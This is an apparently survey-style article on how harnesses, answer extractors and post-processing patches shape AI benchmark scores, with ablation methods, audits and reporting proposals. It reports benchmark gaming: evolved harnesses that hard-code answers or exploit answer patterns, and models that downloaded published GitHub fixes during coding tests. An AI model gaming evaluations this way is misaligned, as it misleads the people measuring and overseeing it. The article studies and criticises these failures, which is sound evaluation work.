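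Other common corrections share this limit. Platt scaling, for example, fits a curve with two adjustable numbers instead of one, but in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the curve kept the answers in the same order for all 22 combinations of model and task.

Users still need the patched number when a decision depends on it. Suppose a clinic sends an answer to a doctor for review whenever the confidence is below 90%. In the 100-answer example, the doctor reviews no answers before the patch, so 25 wrong ones go through. After the patch, the doctor reviews all 100, which is slow but much safer.

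The clinic would gain far more from a model that gave 95% confidence to 60 answers, of which 57 were right, and 45% to the other 40, of which 18 were right. The clinic could then review just the 40 low-confidence answers and miss 3 errors instead of 25. Both this model and the one with the single relabeled confidence have 75 right answers and a calibration error of zero, but they differ on measures of ranking such as AUROC.

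A relabeled confidence may also be inaccurate on new questions. If half of the 100 questions were easy and the model got all of those right, it got only 25 of the 50 hard ones right. A clinic that used the model only for hard questions would see 75% confidence and 50% accuracy, an error of 25 percentage points.

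## Ablations that divide a pipeline's gain by cause

An *ablation* removes one component of a system and measures how much the score falls. Most ablations of AI agents, which use tools over many steps to finish a task, change the harness. This also changes the text the model writes, so these ablations can't isolate the effect of post-processing. Their methods are still useful to a developer who adds several patches at once and has to work out which of them raised the score.

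### Three parts of one gain

In *harness evolution*, software improves a harness automatically while the model's weights stay fixed. The model attempts a group of tasks called the search set, and a second model, often a stronger one, reads the results and edits the harness. After many rounds, the software keeps the version with the highest score. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, divide the resulting gain into three parts:

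1. Score the original harness, $H_0$, and the evolved one, $\hat{H}$, on the search set. The gain is $\Delta S = S(\hat{H}) - S(H_0)$. If a paired significance test can't distinguish it from chance, stop.
2. If the evolved harness uses more computation, give the original harness the same amount, for example by running it several times on each task and combining the answers. Call this version $H_0^{\text{scale}}$.
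3. Find rules in the evolved harness that exploit quirks of the benchmark, such as hard-coded answers, and disable them without changing anything else. Call this version $\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}$.
4. Score both new versions and calculate overfitting ($O$), the gain from extra computation ($T$), and the remainder ($G$):

$$O = S(\hat{H}) - S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}})$$

$$T = S(H_0^{\text{scale}}) - S(H_0)$$

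$$G = S(\hat{H}^{\text{neutral}}) - S(H_0^{\text{scale}})$$

Adding $O$, $T$ and $G$ cancels the scores of the two new versions, leaving $\Delta S = O + T + G$. An AI agent does most of this analysis, and a person reviews how computation was matched and how shortcuts were removed.

In one result, the evolved harness raised Qwen3-4B's score on 48 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. Overfitting accounted for 23% of the gain (3 tasks) and extra computation for another 23% (3 tasks), leaving 54% (7 tasks).

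- **Overfitting (3 tasks):** the evolved harness warned the model whenever a fix added at least 12 lines or deleted at least 8. These limits came from fixes that had passed or failed on the search set, and they could discourage a correct but longer fix elsewhere.
- **Extra computation (3 tasks):** the evolved harness made 1.44 times as many model calls. To match this, the original harness got three attempts at each task instead of two, with credit if any attempt succeeded.
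- **Remainder (7 tasks):** this came from the other changes, such as a message that told the model when an edit had not changed any file.

$O$ is a lower bound on overfitting because the analysis removes only the shortcuts it finds and can separate from the rest of the harness. Any other shortcut stays in the neutral version, which makes $O$ smaller and $G$ larger, so $G$ is an upper bound on the improvement that would carry over to other tasks.

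$G$ can also include the same luck as choosing the best of many patches, because evolution keeps the highest-scoring of many harnesses. If the analysis finds no shortcuts, all of that luck stays in $G$. For two other models on SWE-bench Verified, $G$ made up 100% of the gain, yet both models did worse with the evolved harness than with the original on 50 new tasks. One of those gains was only 4 tasks out of 48.

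The lower bound on $O$ depends on careful removal. If disabling a shortcut also breaks something useful, $O$ will be too high.

### What evolved harnesses gained from

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution software. In the 21 with significant gains, overfitting explained 54% of the gain on average and extra computation 14%. Together they explained more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21. The averages by benchmark, calculated from the individual results, are very different:

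| Benchmark | Results | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice research mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (finding many varied answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overall averages depend on the mix of benchmarks, since 13 of the 21 results come from ALFWorld and LiveMath. Giving the four benchmarks equal weight would lower the share for overfitting to about 44% and raise the share for extra computation to about 22%.

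The most extreme case was on ALFWorld, where a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters had failed every task in the search set. Evolution expanded its harness from 66 lines to 503 and raised its score to 100%. The new harness never called the model. It contained a table of where to look for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes such as taking an object to the fridge to cool it.

This program also won 93.3% of 120 new games, including some with task types missing from the search set, so an ordinary test on new tasks would have made the gain look genuine. Ding and colleagues suggest that Claude Opus 4.8, the stronger model that edited the harness, already knew the benchmark. "Overfitting" may be too harsh a word, since the program is useful to someone who only wants to win at ALFWorld, but the Qwen model contributed nothing to the score.

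On LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions had an option saying that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. That option was the right answer every time. All three kinds of evolution software found this pattern and wrote it into a program, a set of instructions or a prompt. The test questions had the same flaw. With its evolved harness, the small Qwen model correctly answered all 53 test questions with this option and 22 of the 71 without it.

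CREATE rewards longer lists of good, varied answers, and one evolved harness simply called the model 20 times per question. For another model, the original harness beat the evolved one when given the same amount of computation. The raw value of $T$ therefore exceeded the whole gain and $G$ was negative, but they appear as 100% and 0% in the published percentages. Ding and colleagues also cite *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) for the finding that, on an equal budget, evolution doesn't reliably beat sampling many answers or revising one repeatedly.

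The same subtraction is simpler for a pure patch. The outputs are frozen, so the model makes no extra calls and $T$ is zero. A developer can disable one rule at a time and rescore the same outputs.

### Dividing variation between models and harnesses

A different method starts with a grid in which every model runs in every harness. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write the score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $\sigma$ as

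$$y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average is above or below it, and $\beta_h$ is the same for the harness. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is the part of the pair's average that those three terms don't account for, and $\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$ is the difference between one run's score and the pair's average. Squaring each term and summing over the grid gives its share of the total variation.

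In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran each of three models in the same three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each score is the average of two runs.

| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

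The overall average is 58.1. The full harness averages 63.2, so its effect is +5.1, while the effect of GLM-5.1 is +0.1. If the two effects simply added, GLM-5.1 in the full harness would score 63.2 after rounding. It scored 65.5, so the interaction between model and harness is +2.3. Over the whole grid, the model accounts for about 3% of the variation, the harness for 87.5% and the interaction for 9.5%. All three shares include run-to-run noise.

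Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they ran five models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The model accounted for 58% of the variation on average, the harness for 12%, the interaction between model and harness for 12%, and repeated runs for the other 18%.

Both results can be right, because the shares depend on which models and harnesses are in the grid. Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately chose three models with similar leaderboard scores, and their harnesses ranged from one with no error recovery to one with frequent self-checks. Wang and colleagues used released harnesses and more varied models. If the first grid also had a fourth model that scored 20 points below the others' average in every harness, the share attributed to model choice would rise from 3% to about 81%, with the existing results unchanged.

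This also helps explain two other studies. *How good is your harness?* found that picking the best harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, gains about as much as picking the best model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that, across many benchmarks, the range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. Neither ratio is likely to hold for a different selection of systems.

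Zhang, Xu and colleagues also report that changing the harness reversed the ranking of two models in six of nine comparisons. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because a lead can be as small as one success in 200 attempts, which was GLM-5.1's 0.5-point lead over Kimi K2.6 in the minimal harness.

The medical study by Wang and colleagues is more closely related to post-processing because it measured, on two kinds of task, how often each harness delivered an answer that the scorer could read. Answer rates differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points, but on questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Much of the apparent difference in medical skill may therefore come from how often each harness delivers a readable answer.

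### Removing one mechanism at a time

Wang and colleagues also built a harness with three mechanisms they could switch off separately. One summarizes older history when the model's input gets too long, one keeps a written plan in view, and one lists the available tools directly instead of making the model search for them.

GPT-OSS-120B completed 18% of the browser tasks with all three mechanisms switched on. Removing the summaries lowered the score by 17 points, removing the plan by 18 and hiding the tools by 15. These losses add up to 50 points, although the full score was only 18. If a task needs all three mechanisms, removing any one of them loses that task, so the same success is counted three times. When a report presents such losses as each component's contribution, the contributions can therefore add up to more than the pipeline's entire score.

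The opposite can happen when two components do the same job. If either of two patches can repair a citation, removing just one doesn't lower the score, so both look useless. Testing every combination of patches avoids both problems. Three patches have only eight combinations, which take little compute to score on saved outputs.

An ablation can also overstate the importance of a mechanism that seldom runs. In the released harnesses, summarization happened in 2–5% of attempts. Wang and colleagues gave their own harness a shorter input limit so that summarization would run more often. The result shows how much summaries help on a long task, but a typical user of the released harnesses would lose much less without them.

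### A 15.6-point range and a 0–8-point range

Two studies of coding agents seem to conflict on how much the harness matters. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analyzed public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. For models that appeared with at least two harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst harness was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine harnesses, a range of 29.8 points.

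Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran a controlled comparison of three harnesses with two models on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. With the same model, the harnesses' scores differed by 0 to 8 points. Only the largest gap was close to statistically significant, with an interval from 0 to 18 points. (Another table in the paper lists slightly fewer solved tasks, which would make the largest gap 10 points.) Token use differed far more, with one harness using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

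Several differences in design could explain the contrast:

- **Control:** each team on the SWE-bench leaderboard chose its own prompts, budget and submission date, so its harness's score also reflects its effort. Three submissions with the same model and the same named harness solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Vats and Golev used largely identical prompts and the same time limit.
- **Age:** the leaderboard entries date from 2023 to 2025 and include early designs. The controlled study compared three harnesses in current use.
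- **Number of harnesses:** the gap between best and worst tends to grow as more harnesses enter the comparison. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range for nine harnesses is about 1.75 times the range for three.
- **Sample size:** with 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, so the controlled study could easily have missed a real difference of 5 points.

The models and benchmarks differ too. Repeat leaderboard submissions of the same model and harness had a median range of 5.4 points, so noise and small updates probably explain some, but not most, of the 15.6 points.

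*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) provides the best evidence on this question because it includes repeated runs with nothing changed. Liu and Han tested seven models in three harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did switching harnesses. Switching models changed 26%. On 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

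Liu and Han did find some large effects for particular pairs of model and harness. With Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two. The model's responses sometimes hit a length limit, and OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue. This ended 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed. A higher limit raised successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146, though chance could explain that rise. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent.

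Settings outside the harness can also produce a gap. In early runs with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked the network. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that switching harness with the same OpenAI model lowered the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, but that a larger budget for each task closed the gap, apparently because the slower harness had run out of time.

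### The GAIA comparison and its tools

GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered hypotheses and then tested five models in three harnesses. The first harness alternates between reasoning and acting (ReAct), the second has separate roles for planning, acting and rating progress, and the third writes a full plan before acting.

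In the main result, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with the three-role harness, a 28-point gap. These scores exclude attempts that failed because of a software error at the model's provider. Counting those attempts as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. The errors mostly affected the two planning harnesses, so 14 is probably too low, but 28 could be too high if the excluded questions were harder than average.

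ReAct also had different web tools and no text editor, as Starace acknowledges, so the gap reflects differences in tools as well as control code. The two planning harnesses had the same tools, and a statistical model estimated nearly equal advantages over ReAct for them with Claude Opus 4.7, so the tools might explain much of the gap for Claude. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% with the plan-first harness and 75.2% with the three-role one, a difference that the tools can't explain.

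Starace had predicted that the harness would matter less for more capable models, but on the harder questions the gap was largest for the most capable of the three Claude models.

Harness effects can also cancel out when averaged across models in tests of safety-related behavior. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured whether four models followed banking conduct rules under five harnesses. The models' average compliance ranged from 87.3% to 92.1%, depending on the harness. But one model, qwen3.8-flash-next, was the most compliant of the four when the harness included a reviewer (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the bank's policy (82.1%). The overall evidence that harness effects differ between models was suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

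### A harness that hid the models

A harness can also make different models look the same. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent has to download trade records page by page, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit the cleaned data. The original harness did all of this, and the model only filled in a few blanks. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

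The scorer was also flawed because it checked the format of the submission and the agent's report about its work, but never compared the records with the true ones. Invented records scored 0.987 out of 1, the same as correct records.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues then changed the harness and the scorer separately. In the new harness, the model made every decision, and the new scorer calculated F1 against the true records. They ran seven models five times each on one task. These are four of the results:

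| Model | Old harness, old scorer | Old harness, new scorer | New harness, old scorer | New harness, new scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

Both the harness and the scorer had to change for the scores to reflect what each model had done. With the old harness, all seven models submitted byte-identical data on every run, so no scorer could have distinguished them. The new harness alone separated the models, but the old scorer gave GPT-5 only 0.768 for perfect data and gave Llama 0.523 for data with no correct records.

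Four of the seven models still tied at 1.000 on this task. In a larger test with eight models, five tasks and ten runs of each, average scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.000 for Llama and Qwen2.5-7B.

Llama completed some of the steps despite those zeros. It retrieved about 83% of the records when a partly automated harness wrote the final file, but submitted an empty file when it had to write out the data itself. As with a relaxed parser, having a program write the file hides a failure if delivering the file is part of the task, and restores credit otherwise.

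## What published reports disclose and what they should

Published reports often leave out the pipeline details that readers need to interpret a score, and sometimes the benchmark's own documentation does too.

### Settings that eight benchmarks left out

For their cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues tried to reconstruct eight benchmarks from their documentation and released code, then ran ten models on them. The benchmarks contain 23 tasks and 48,662 scored questions. For each one, the auditors looked for nine settings, such as the prompt template, the token limit, the extraction rule and the treatment of invalid answers.

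The documentation left 36 of these 72 settings undefined. Another 8 were contradictory, usually because the code didn't do what the documentation described. The remaining 28 were stated and consistent with the code. None of the eight benchmarks documented its stop sequences, which are strings that end a response as soon as the model writes them. In RedSage-Bench, the released code ended each response at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 while it was still reasoning.

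The auditors found 15 kinds of failure that can change a score without changing the model's ability. Every benchmark had at least two. Several moved one model's score by more than 80 points, but only some count as post-processing, because others changed the text the model wrote. The table gives examples of both.

| Change | Model | Before | After | Same saved text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the response continue past the first line break | Qwen3.6 | 0.0% | 85.9% | No |
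| Use the sampling settings in the paper instead of the code's defaults | Primus-Merged | 17.2% | 57.2% | No |
| Count unreadable answers as wrong instead of dropping them | Primus-Nemotron | 100.0% | 9.4% | Yes |
| Give unreadable severity ratings the worst score instead of dropping them | Gemma-4 | 85.4% | 0.0% | Yes |
| Also give credit for naming a related group of attackers | Qwen3.6 | 32.0% | 62.0% | Yes |

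Berriche and colleagues then ran every model through one common pipeline. Nine of the ten models, all but GPT-5.4, moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a 100-question exam, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, so the new order was closer to the reverse of the old one than to the original. The four models specialized for cybersecurity each fell three to seven places on this exam. But on CTI-Bench none of the four fell and two rose three places, so the audit doesn't show that specialized models are overrated in general.

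Most of this reordering is not evidence about post-processing, because the common pipeline also changed prompts and token limits, so the models wrote new answers. To separate the two effects, the auditors applied one simple extraction rule to both the old and the new answers, then switched extractors on the new answers alone. On AthenaBench, the rank correlation was 0.34 when only the answers changed and 0.99 when only the extractor changed, so the new answers caused nearly all the reordering. On SECURE, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.58, so the extractor mattered more. The new answers had the larger effect on five of the eight benchmarks.

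The common pipeline may itself be biased, since GPT-5.4 graded the answers and was also one of the ten models. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded the saved answers from the nine models other than GPT-5.4 and agreed with 99.6% of GPT-5.4's verdicts. Human annotators read 120 deliberately difficult cases and found that GPT-5.4 had graded 113 correctly. The choice of grader probably had little effect on the rankings.

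An undocumented setting is a reason to check a score, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong. Epoch AI compared four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The programs use four different prompts and three different default temperatures, yet developers' published scores match those from independent runs. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one model, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that chance could explain with so few questions.

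### A result withdrawn over a character limit

*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compares two ways of helping a model answer questions about 24 research papers. In one, a program retrieved passages from the papers. In the other, the model browsed a wiki it had made from the papers. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the same 13 questions both ways. A third version, added later, split each question into smaller ones and retrieved passages for each.

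In the study's citation check, Claude divided the saved answers into single claims, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the cited text supported each one. At first the wiki looked much better, with 40.2% of its cited claims supported, compared with 18.9% for basic retrieval. Cochran suggested that compiling a wiki stores evidence in a form close to the claims a model later makes.

The scoring script had in fact cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters. Retrieved passages were about 2,500 characters long and wiki excerpts about 430. The cut therefore affected 128 of the 132 cited claims from basic retrieval and none of the 241 from the wiki. Cochran removed the limit and scored the same claims again:

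| System | Supported, original | Supported, corrected | Unsupported, original | Unsupported, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic retrieval | 18.9% | 53.8% | 34.1% | 12.1% |
| Retrieval with smaller questions | 19.2% | 32.4% | 41.6% | 32.0% |
| Wiki | 40.2% | 41.5% | 6.2% | 7.1% |

The remaining claims had partial support or contradicted the source. Basic retrieval gained 35 points and overtook the wiki, although no answer had changed. Language models' verdicts can vary between runs, so Cochran also repeated the basic retrieval scoring with the limit in place. The repeat changed 19 of the 132 verdicts and gave a supported rate of 22.7%. Removing the limit changed 57, so random variation explains only a small part of the correction.

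The error came to light when two annotators labeled 100 of the claims. They agreed with each other on 94, but the original scoring matched one annotator on only 54 and the other on 50. The corrected scoring matched them on 69 and 65, still below the 70% minimum that Cochran had set in advance. Both annotators judged that the cited sources supported 78% of the retrieval claims. For the wiki claims, one annotator's figure was 78% and the other's was 86%. The sample was too small to establish a difference between retrieval and wiki.

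Cochran withdrew the claim that the wiki had an advantage, the explanation for it, and a recommendation to use the wiki when citations matter. The study's preregistered results still stand because they did not depend on this analysis. Even the corrected figures only measure whether a claim matches the wiki page it cites, and that page may misstate the original paper.

The first version of the paper did not mention the limit. If it had given the limit and the typical passage lengths, a careful reader could have predicted which system would lose. Testing the scorer for consistency would not have revealed the problem, because its verdicts on the same incomplete passages were mostly the same each time. Cochran could fix the result because the answers, claims and cited passages had all been saved.

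### How often papers name their software

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) surveyed more than 35,000 papers from five leading machine learning and language conferences between 2023 and 2025 to see whether they named the inference engine, the software that runs a model and produces its text. Using a language model to sort the papers, they identified 9,018 whose authors had run an openly available model themselves. Of the 2,257 papers that provided no code, only 820 (36%) named the engine.

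That figure doesn't cover the other three quarters of the papers, which linked to code or a project page and in many cases gave some information about their software. Across the survey's categories, a total of at least 4,860 of the 9,018 papers (54%) either named the engine or provided a file listing the software their code needs. Such a file may omit the engine's version or, in some cases, the engine itself. Pape and colleagues' phrase "rarely reported" is perhaps too strong for engine names, but a reader often can't reconstruct the exact set-up.

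The engine that runs a model can greatly affect its score. Pape and colleagues ran the same models with the same prompts and hardware in six engines. On grade-school math, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 78.5% in the reference engine and 61.9% in Ollama. By default, Ollama penalizes repeated words, which interferes with step-by-step calculation. Turning the penalty off raised the model's accuracy by 11.7 points.

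The choice of engine isn't post-processing, because it changes the text the model writes. But the survey gives an idea of how much papers are likely to disclose about less visible software, such as a few lines of code that clean up answers. Unlike an engine, that code often has no name or version number, and no comparable survey has counted how often papers describe it.

Comparisons of AI agents have a related problem. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) searched earlier work for results on nine agent benchmarks. They found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of the models on their list in the same harness. Comparing more than three of these models on any of the other seven meant combining results from different harnesses. The list ends with models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so coverage may have improved since. Kapoor and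 colleagues filled many of the gaps by running the models themselves.

### Whether to score the model or the system

Some evaluators argue that the whole system's score is the one that matters because users interact with the whole system. Someone reading an AI research report, for instance, sees the finished citations, not the draft. A model may also depend on other software by design. In Claude's Research feature, the draft report has a citation recall of zero because a separate agent adds the citations, so that score doesn't measure how well the model could cite.

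It's also hard to find a neutral pipeline for testing a model alone. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 work tasks, and no harness was best for every model. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 65.1 out of 100 in a harness called OpenCode but 25.9 in one called Goose. A standard harness will therefore suit some models better than others. To measure the most that current AI can do, Epoch AI recommends using leading products such as Claude Code.

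This second argument is weaker than the 39-point gap makes it seem. Yao and colleagues also picked the best harness for each model on some tasks and tested those choices on others. Compared with using one well-chosen harness for all ten models, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points and raised the share of tasks completed perfectly by 2.5 to 2.7 points. At least on these tasks, most models therefore lose little by using a sensible shared harness.

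The opposing view is that a claim about a model should include the model's unpatched score. Other companies that build products on the model don't receive the developer's patches. The same patch would often raise a rival's score too, in which case the gain doesn't show which model is better. Mixing patched and unpatched scores over several years would make software improvements look like model improvements. The unpatched score also matters for safety, because a filter can fail, and someone who downloads an open model can remove it.

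Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing models because customizing the harness for each model can tune it to the benchmark.

Both views are right about different claims, and the disagreement mostly disappears once a report states which claim it is making:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This product gives answers with supporting sources. | The system score, from the pipeline that users have |
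| The new version of the product is better than the old one. | The system scores of both versions |
| The new model is better than the old one. | Scores for both models with the same post-processing |
| The patch improves citations. | Scores with and without the patch on the same saved answers |
| The model relies on the sources it cites. | A test that changes the sources |

Comparing one company's system score with another company's model score supports none of these claims.

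Since even a model score depends on an extractor, it should come with the share of answers that the extractor couldn't read.

### Proposals for better reports

Researchers have made three main kinds of proposal. The simplest is to publish the full scoring rule. Verma asks for the extraction and normalization rule along with the token limit, prompt, exact model version and statistical uncertainty. Berriche and colleagues go further and ask for the extractor as code that others can run. If a language model extracts the answers, they want its prompt and settings too. With working code, readers can answer many questions that a description leaves open, such as whether "the last number" includes a number inside a citation.

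The second proposal is to record these details in a shared format. Berriche and colleagues suggest an "evaluation pipeline card" for every task, with one version for people and another for software. It covers the data, prompt, extraction, scoring, treatment of invalid answers and any known weaknesses. They have also published their results on Every Eval Ever, a public repository of evaluation results in a common format. Evaluation Cards, a related project, links each score to the exact benchmark, subset and metric behind it. People who run leaderboards could then decline to rank scores from different pipelines against each other.

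A card is useful only if its entries are specific. The machine-readable example from Berriche and colleagues lists the extraction method as "pinned semantic extractor", which a reader can't run without finding the prompt elsewhere. The proposed fields also don't explicitly cover how much of each source the scorer reads, the detail missing from Cochran's first version. That field would be easy to add, but no list of fields will anticipate every error. Publishing the saved answers is a better safeguard because others can then rescore them, much as the Open LLM Leaderboard corrected its math results by re-evaluating every model.

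The third proposal is to publish a result for every configuration instead of one score per model. Yao and colleagues report results and costs for every pairing of model and harness they tested. Their results show why one summary number can mislead. OpenCode had the highest average score overall, but OpenClaw completed slightly more tasks perfectly and cost about a third less per task. They ran each combination once per task, so small differences between scores may be due to chance.

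Kapoor and colleagues share the complete logs of their agents' runs as well as the scores. After paying for the runs, they read the logs, found that one harness had leaked test data, and dropped its results. Pape and colleagues ask for the score on each question. With those scores, readers can compare two systems on the same questions, which allows a more sensitive statistical test.

### A minimal report

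These proposals would help readers understand a pipeline, but they don't require anyone to measure how much a patch contributed, even though four scores and a few hours of reading are enough.

Suppose a company replaces its model and adds a patch at the same time. The benchmark has 1,000 questions with short answers, and its published extractor accepts only a line beginning "Final answer:". When the extractor finds nothing, the patch looks for an answer elsewhere in the response and rewrites it in the required form. The company announces that its score has risen from 62% to 77%.

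To show where the 15 points came from, the company saves one response to each question from each model and scores both sets twice. All the figures are invented.

| | Without the patch | With the patch | Gain from the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 62.0% | 74.0% | 12.0 |
| New model | 71.0% | 77.0% | 6.0 |
| Gain from the new model | 9.0 | 3.0 | |

The new model adds 9 points without the patch but only 3 with it. The patch adds 12 points to the old model and 6 to the new one. The announcement's 15 points can therefore be split into 9 for the model and 6 for the patch, or 12 for the patch and 3 for the model, depending on which is counted first. Neither split is more correct. The company could average them and credit the model with 6 points and the patch with 9, but the average would hide the table's most informative result, which is that each change adds less when the other is already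 present.

That part is the *interaction*, the difference between the patch's two gains:

$$(77 - 71) - (74 - 62) = -6.$$

If the interaction were zero, the patch would help both models equally, and the gain from the new model would be the same in both columns. Here the interaction is negative, so the patch helps the new model less, probably because the new model more often writes its answer in the required form. A positive interaction would mean that the patch helps the new model more, which would be a reason to ask whether the company wrote the patch while looking at the new model's answers to these same questions.

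If the patch's gains for the two models fell on unrelated questions, the standard error of the interaction would be about 1.3 points, so −6 is very unlikely to be noise. Readers should check the formula before comparing this figure with published ones. Yao and colleagues, like the earlier studies of models and harnesses, use a definition that gives a quarter of this figure in a two-by-two table, or −1.5 for the new model with the patch.

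The report also needs a human-checked sample to separate restored credit from unearned credit. Each model's responses fall into three groups, and the company has someone read 50 from each without knowing which model wrote them or how the program marked them.

| Group | Old model, responses | Old model, right in sample | New model, responses | New model, right in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credited without the patch | 620 | 49 of 50 | 710 | 49 of 50 |
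| Credited only with the patch | 120 | 48 of 50 | 60 | 40 of 50 |
| Never credited | 260 | 2 of 50 | 230 | 2 of 50 |

The patch mostly restores credit for correct answers. It is less accurate on the new model, where a fifth of the credit it added went to wrong answers. That would be about 12 responses out of 1,000.

Weighting each group's share of right answers by its size gives an estimated accuracy of 73.3% for the old model and 75.3% for the new one. Because the samples are small, the 2-point difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the new model could be anywhere from 2 points worse to 6 points better. About three quarters of the variance comes from the large group that needed no patch, so reading more of those responses would narrow the range fastest.

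The company can fairly say that its product's score rose by 15 points and that the new model follows the required format more often, but not that the new model is 15 points better at answering the questions. Adding the patch to the old model would have produced most of the improvement.

Along with the two tables, the report should include:

- the code for the extractor and the patch, or at least an exact description;
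- the number of responses that the extractor could not read, and how the score treats them;
- any limit on how much of a response or source the scorer reads;
- which questions the developers looked at while writing the patch, and how many versions they tried.

The same design works for citations, with statements in place of questions. The reader should then have the full source, not just the passage the patch selected. If the patch gives the model another turn to write, the saved answers are not enough and the company has to run the model again. The subtraction in *Harness-Delta Attribution* serves a similar purpose for larger changes to a harness, but it also needs new runs.

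### Cost and trade secrets

For a patch, most of this takes little extra time or money. The company in the example would have run both models anyway, and an extractor can rescore 2,000 saved responses with very little compute. Reading 300 short responses at a minute each takes five hours.

Using a language model as the scorer costs more but can still be cheap. Cochran's original citation analysis of 466 claims cost about $2. Correcting the main comparison, including the repeat with the limit in place, took 505 more calls to the scorer, which used about 325,000 input tokens and 113,000 output tokens.

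Cost is a stronger objection for agents. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, a little under $2 each. At that price, one additional score on a 500-task benchmark would cost about $900, and long tasks with expensive models could cost far more. A developer might reasonably use a random subset of tasks for the extra scores, as long as the report gives the resulting uncertainty. A company that retired a model without saving its answers also can't fill in the first row of the table for that model. Companies can avoid this problem with current models by saving their answers.

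The other objection is that a patch may be a trade secret. A company can keep the code private and still publish the four scores, which show how much the patch helps but not how it works. It can also describe the patch's limits, for example that it adds citations but never changes the wording. Partial disclosure has precedents. Berriche and colleagues, for example, publish overall scores and pipeline settings but withhold the content of individual questions.

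Outsiders would still have to trust the company's numbers. The company could partly address this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the saved answers, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who later sees the answers under a confidentiality agreement could use the hash to check that they haven't changed, then run the patch and confirm the scores. Cochran published hashes for the study's data files.

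Outside researchers can't easily produce the unpatched scores, because a commercial service may already have filtered or changed the text they receive. Berriche and colleagues turned off the content filters on the two commercial models they tested, but a customer can't turn off a step the provider doesn't disclose. For such services, Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the provider, the exact model name, the date, all the settings, and any version code the service returns. They also recommend repeating important tests, since the provider may change hidden parts of the system at any time.

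These details make a result easier to check, but a system's score still doesn't measure the model alone. If a company keeps even the four scores secret, its published number can support a claim about the product on the date of the test, but not about how much the model improved.
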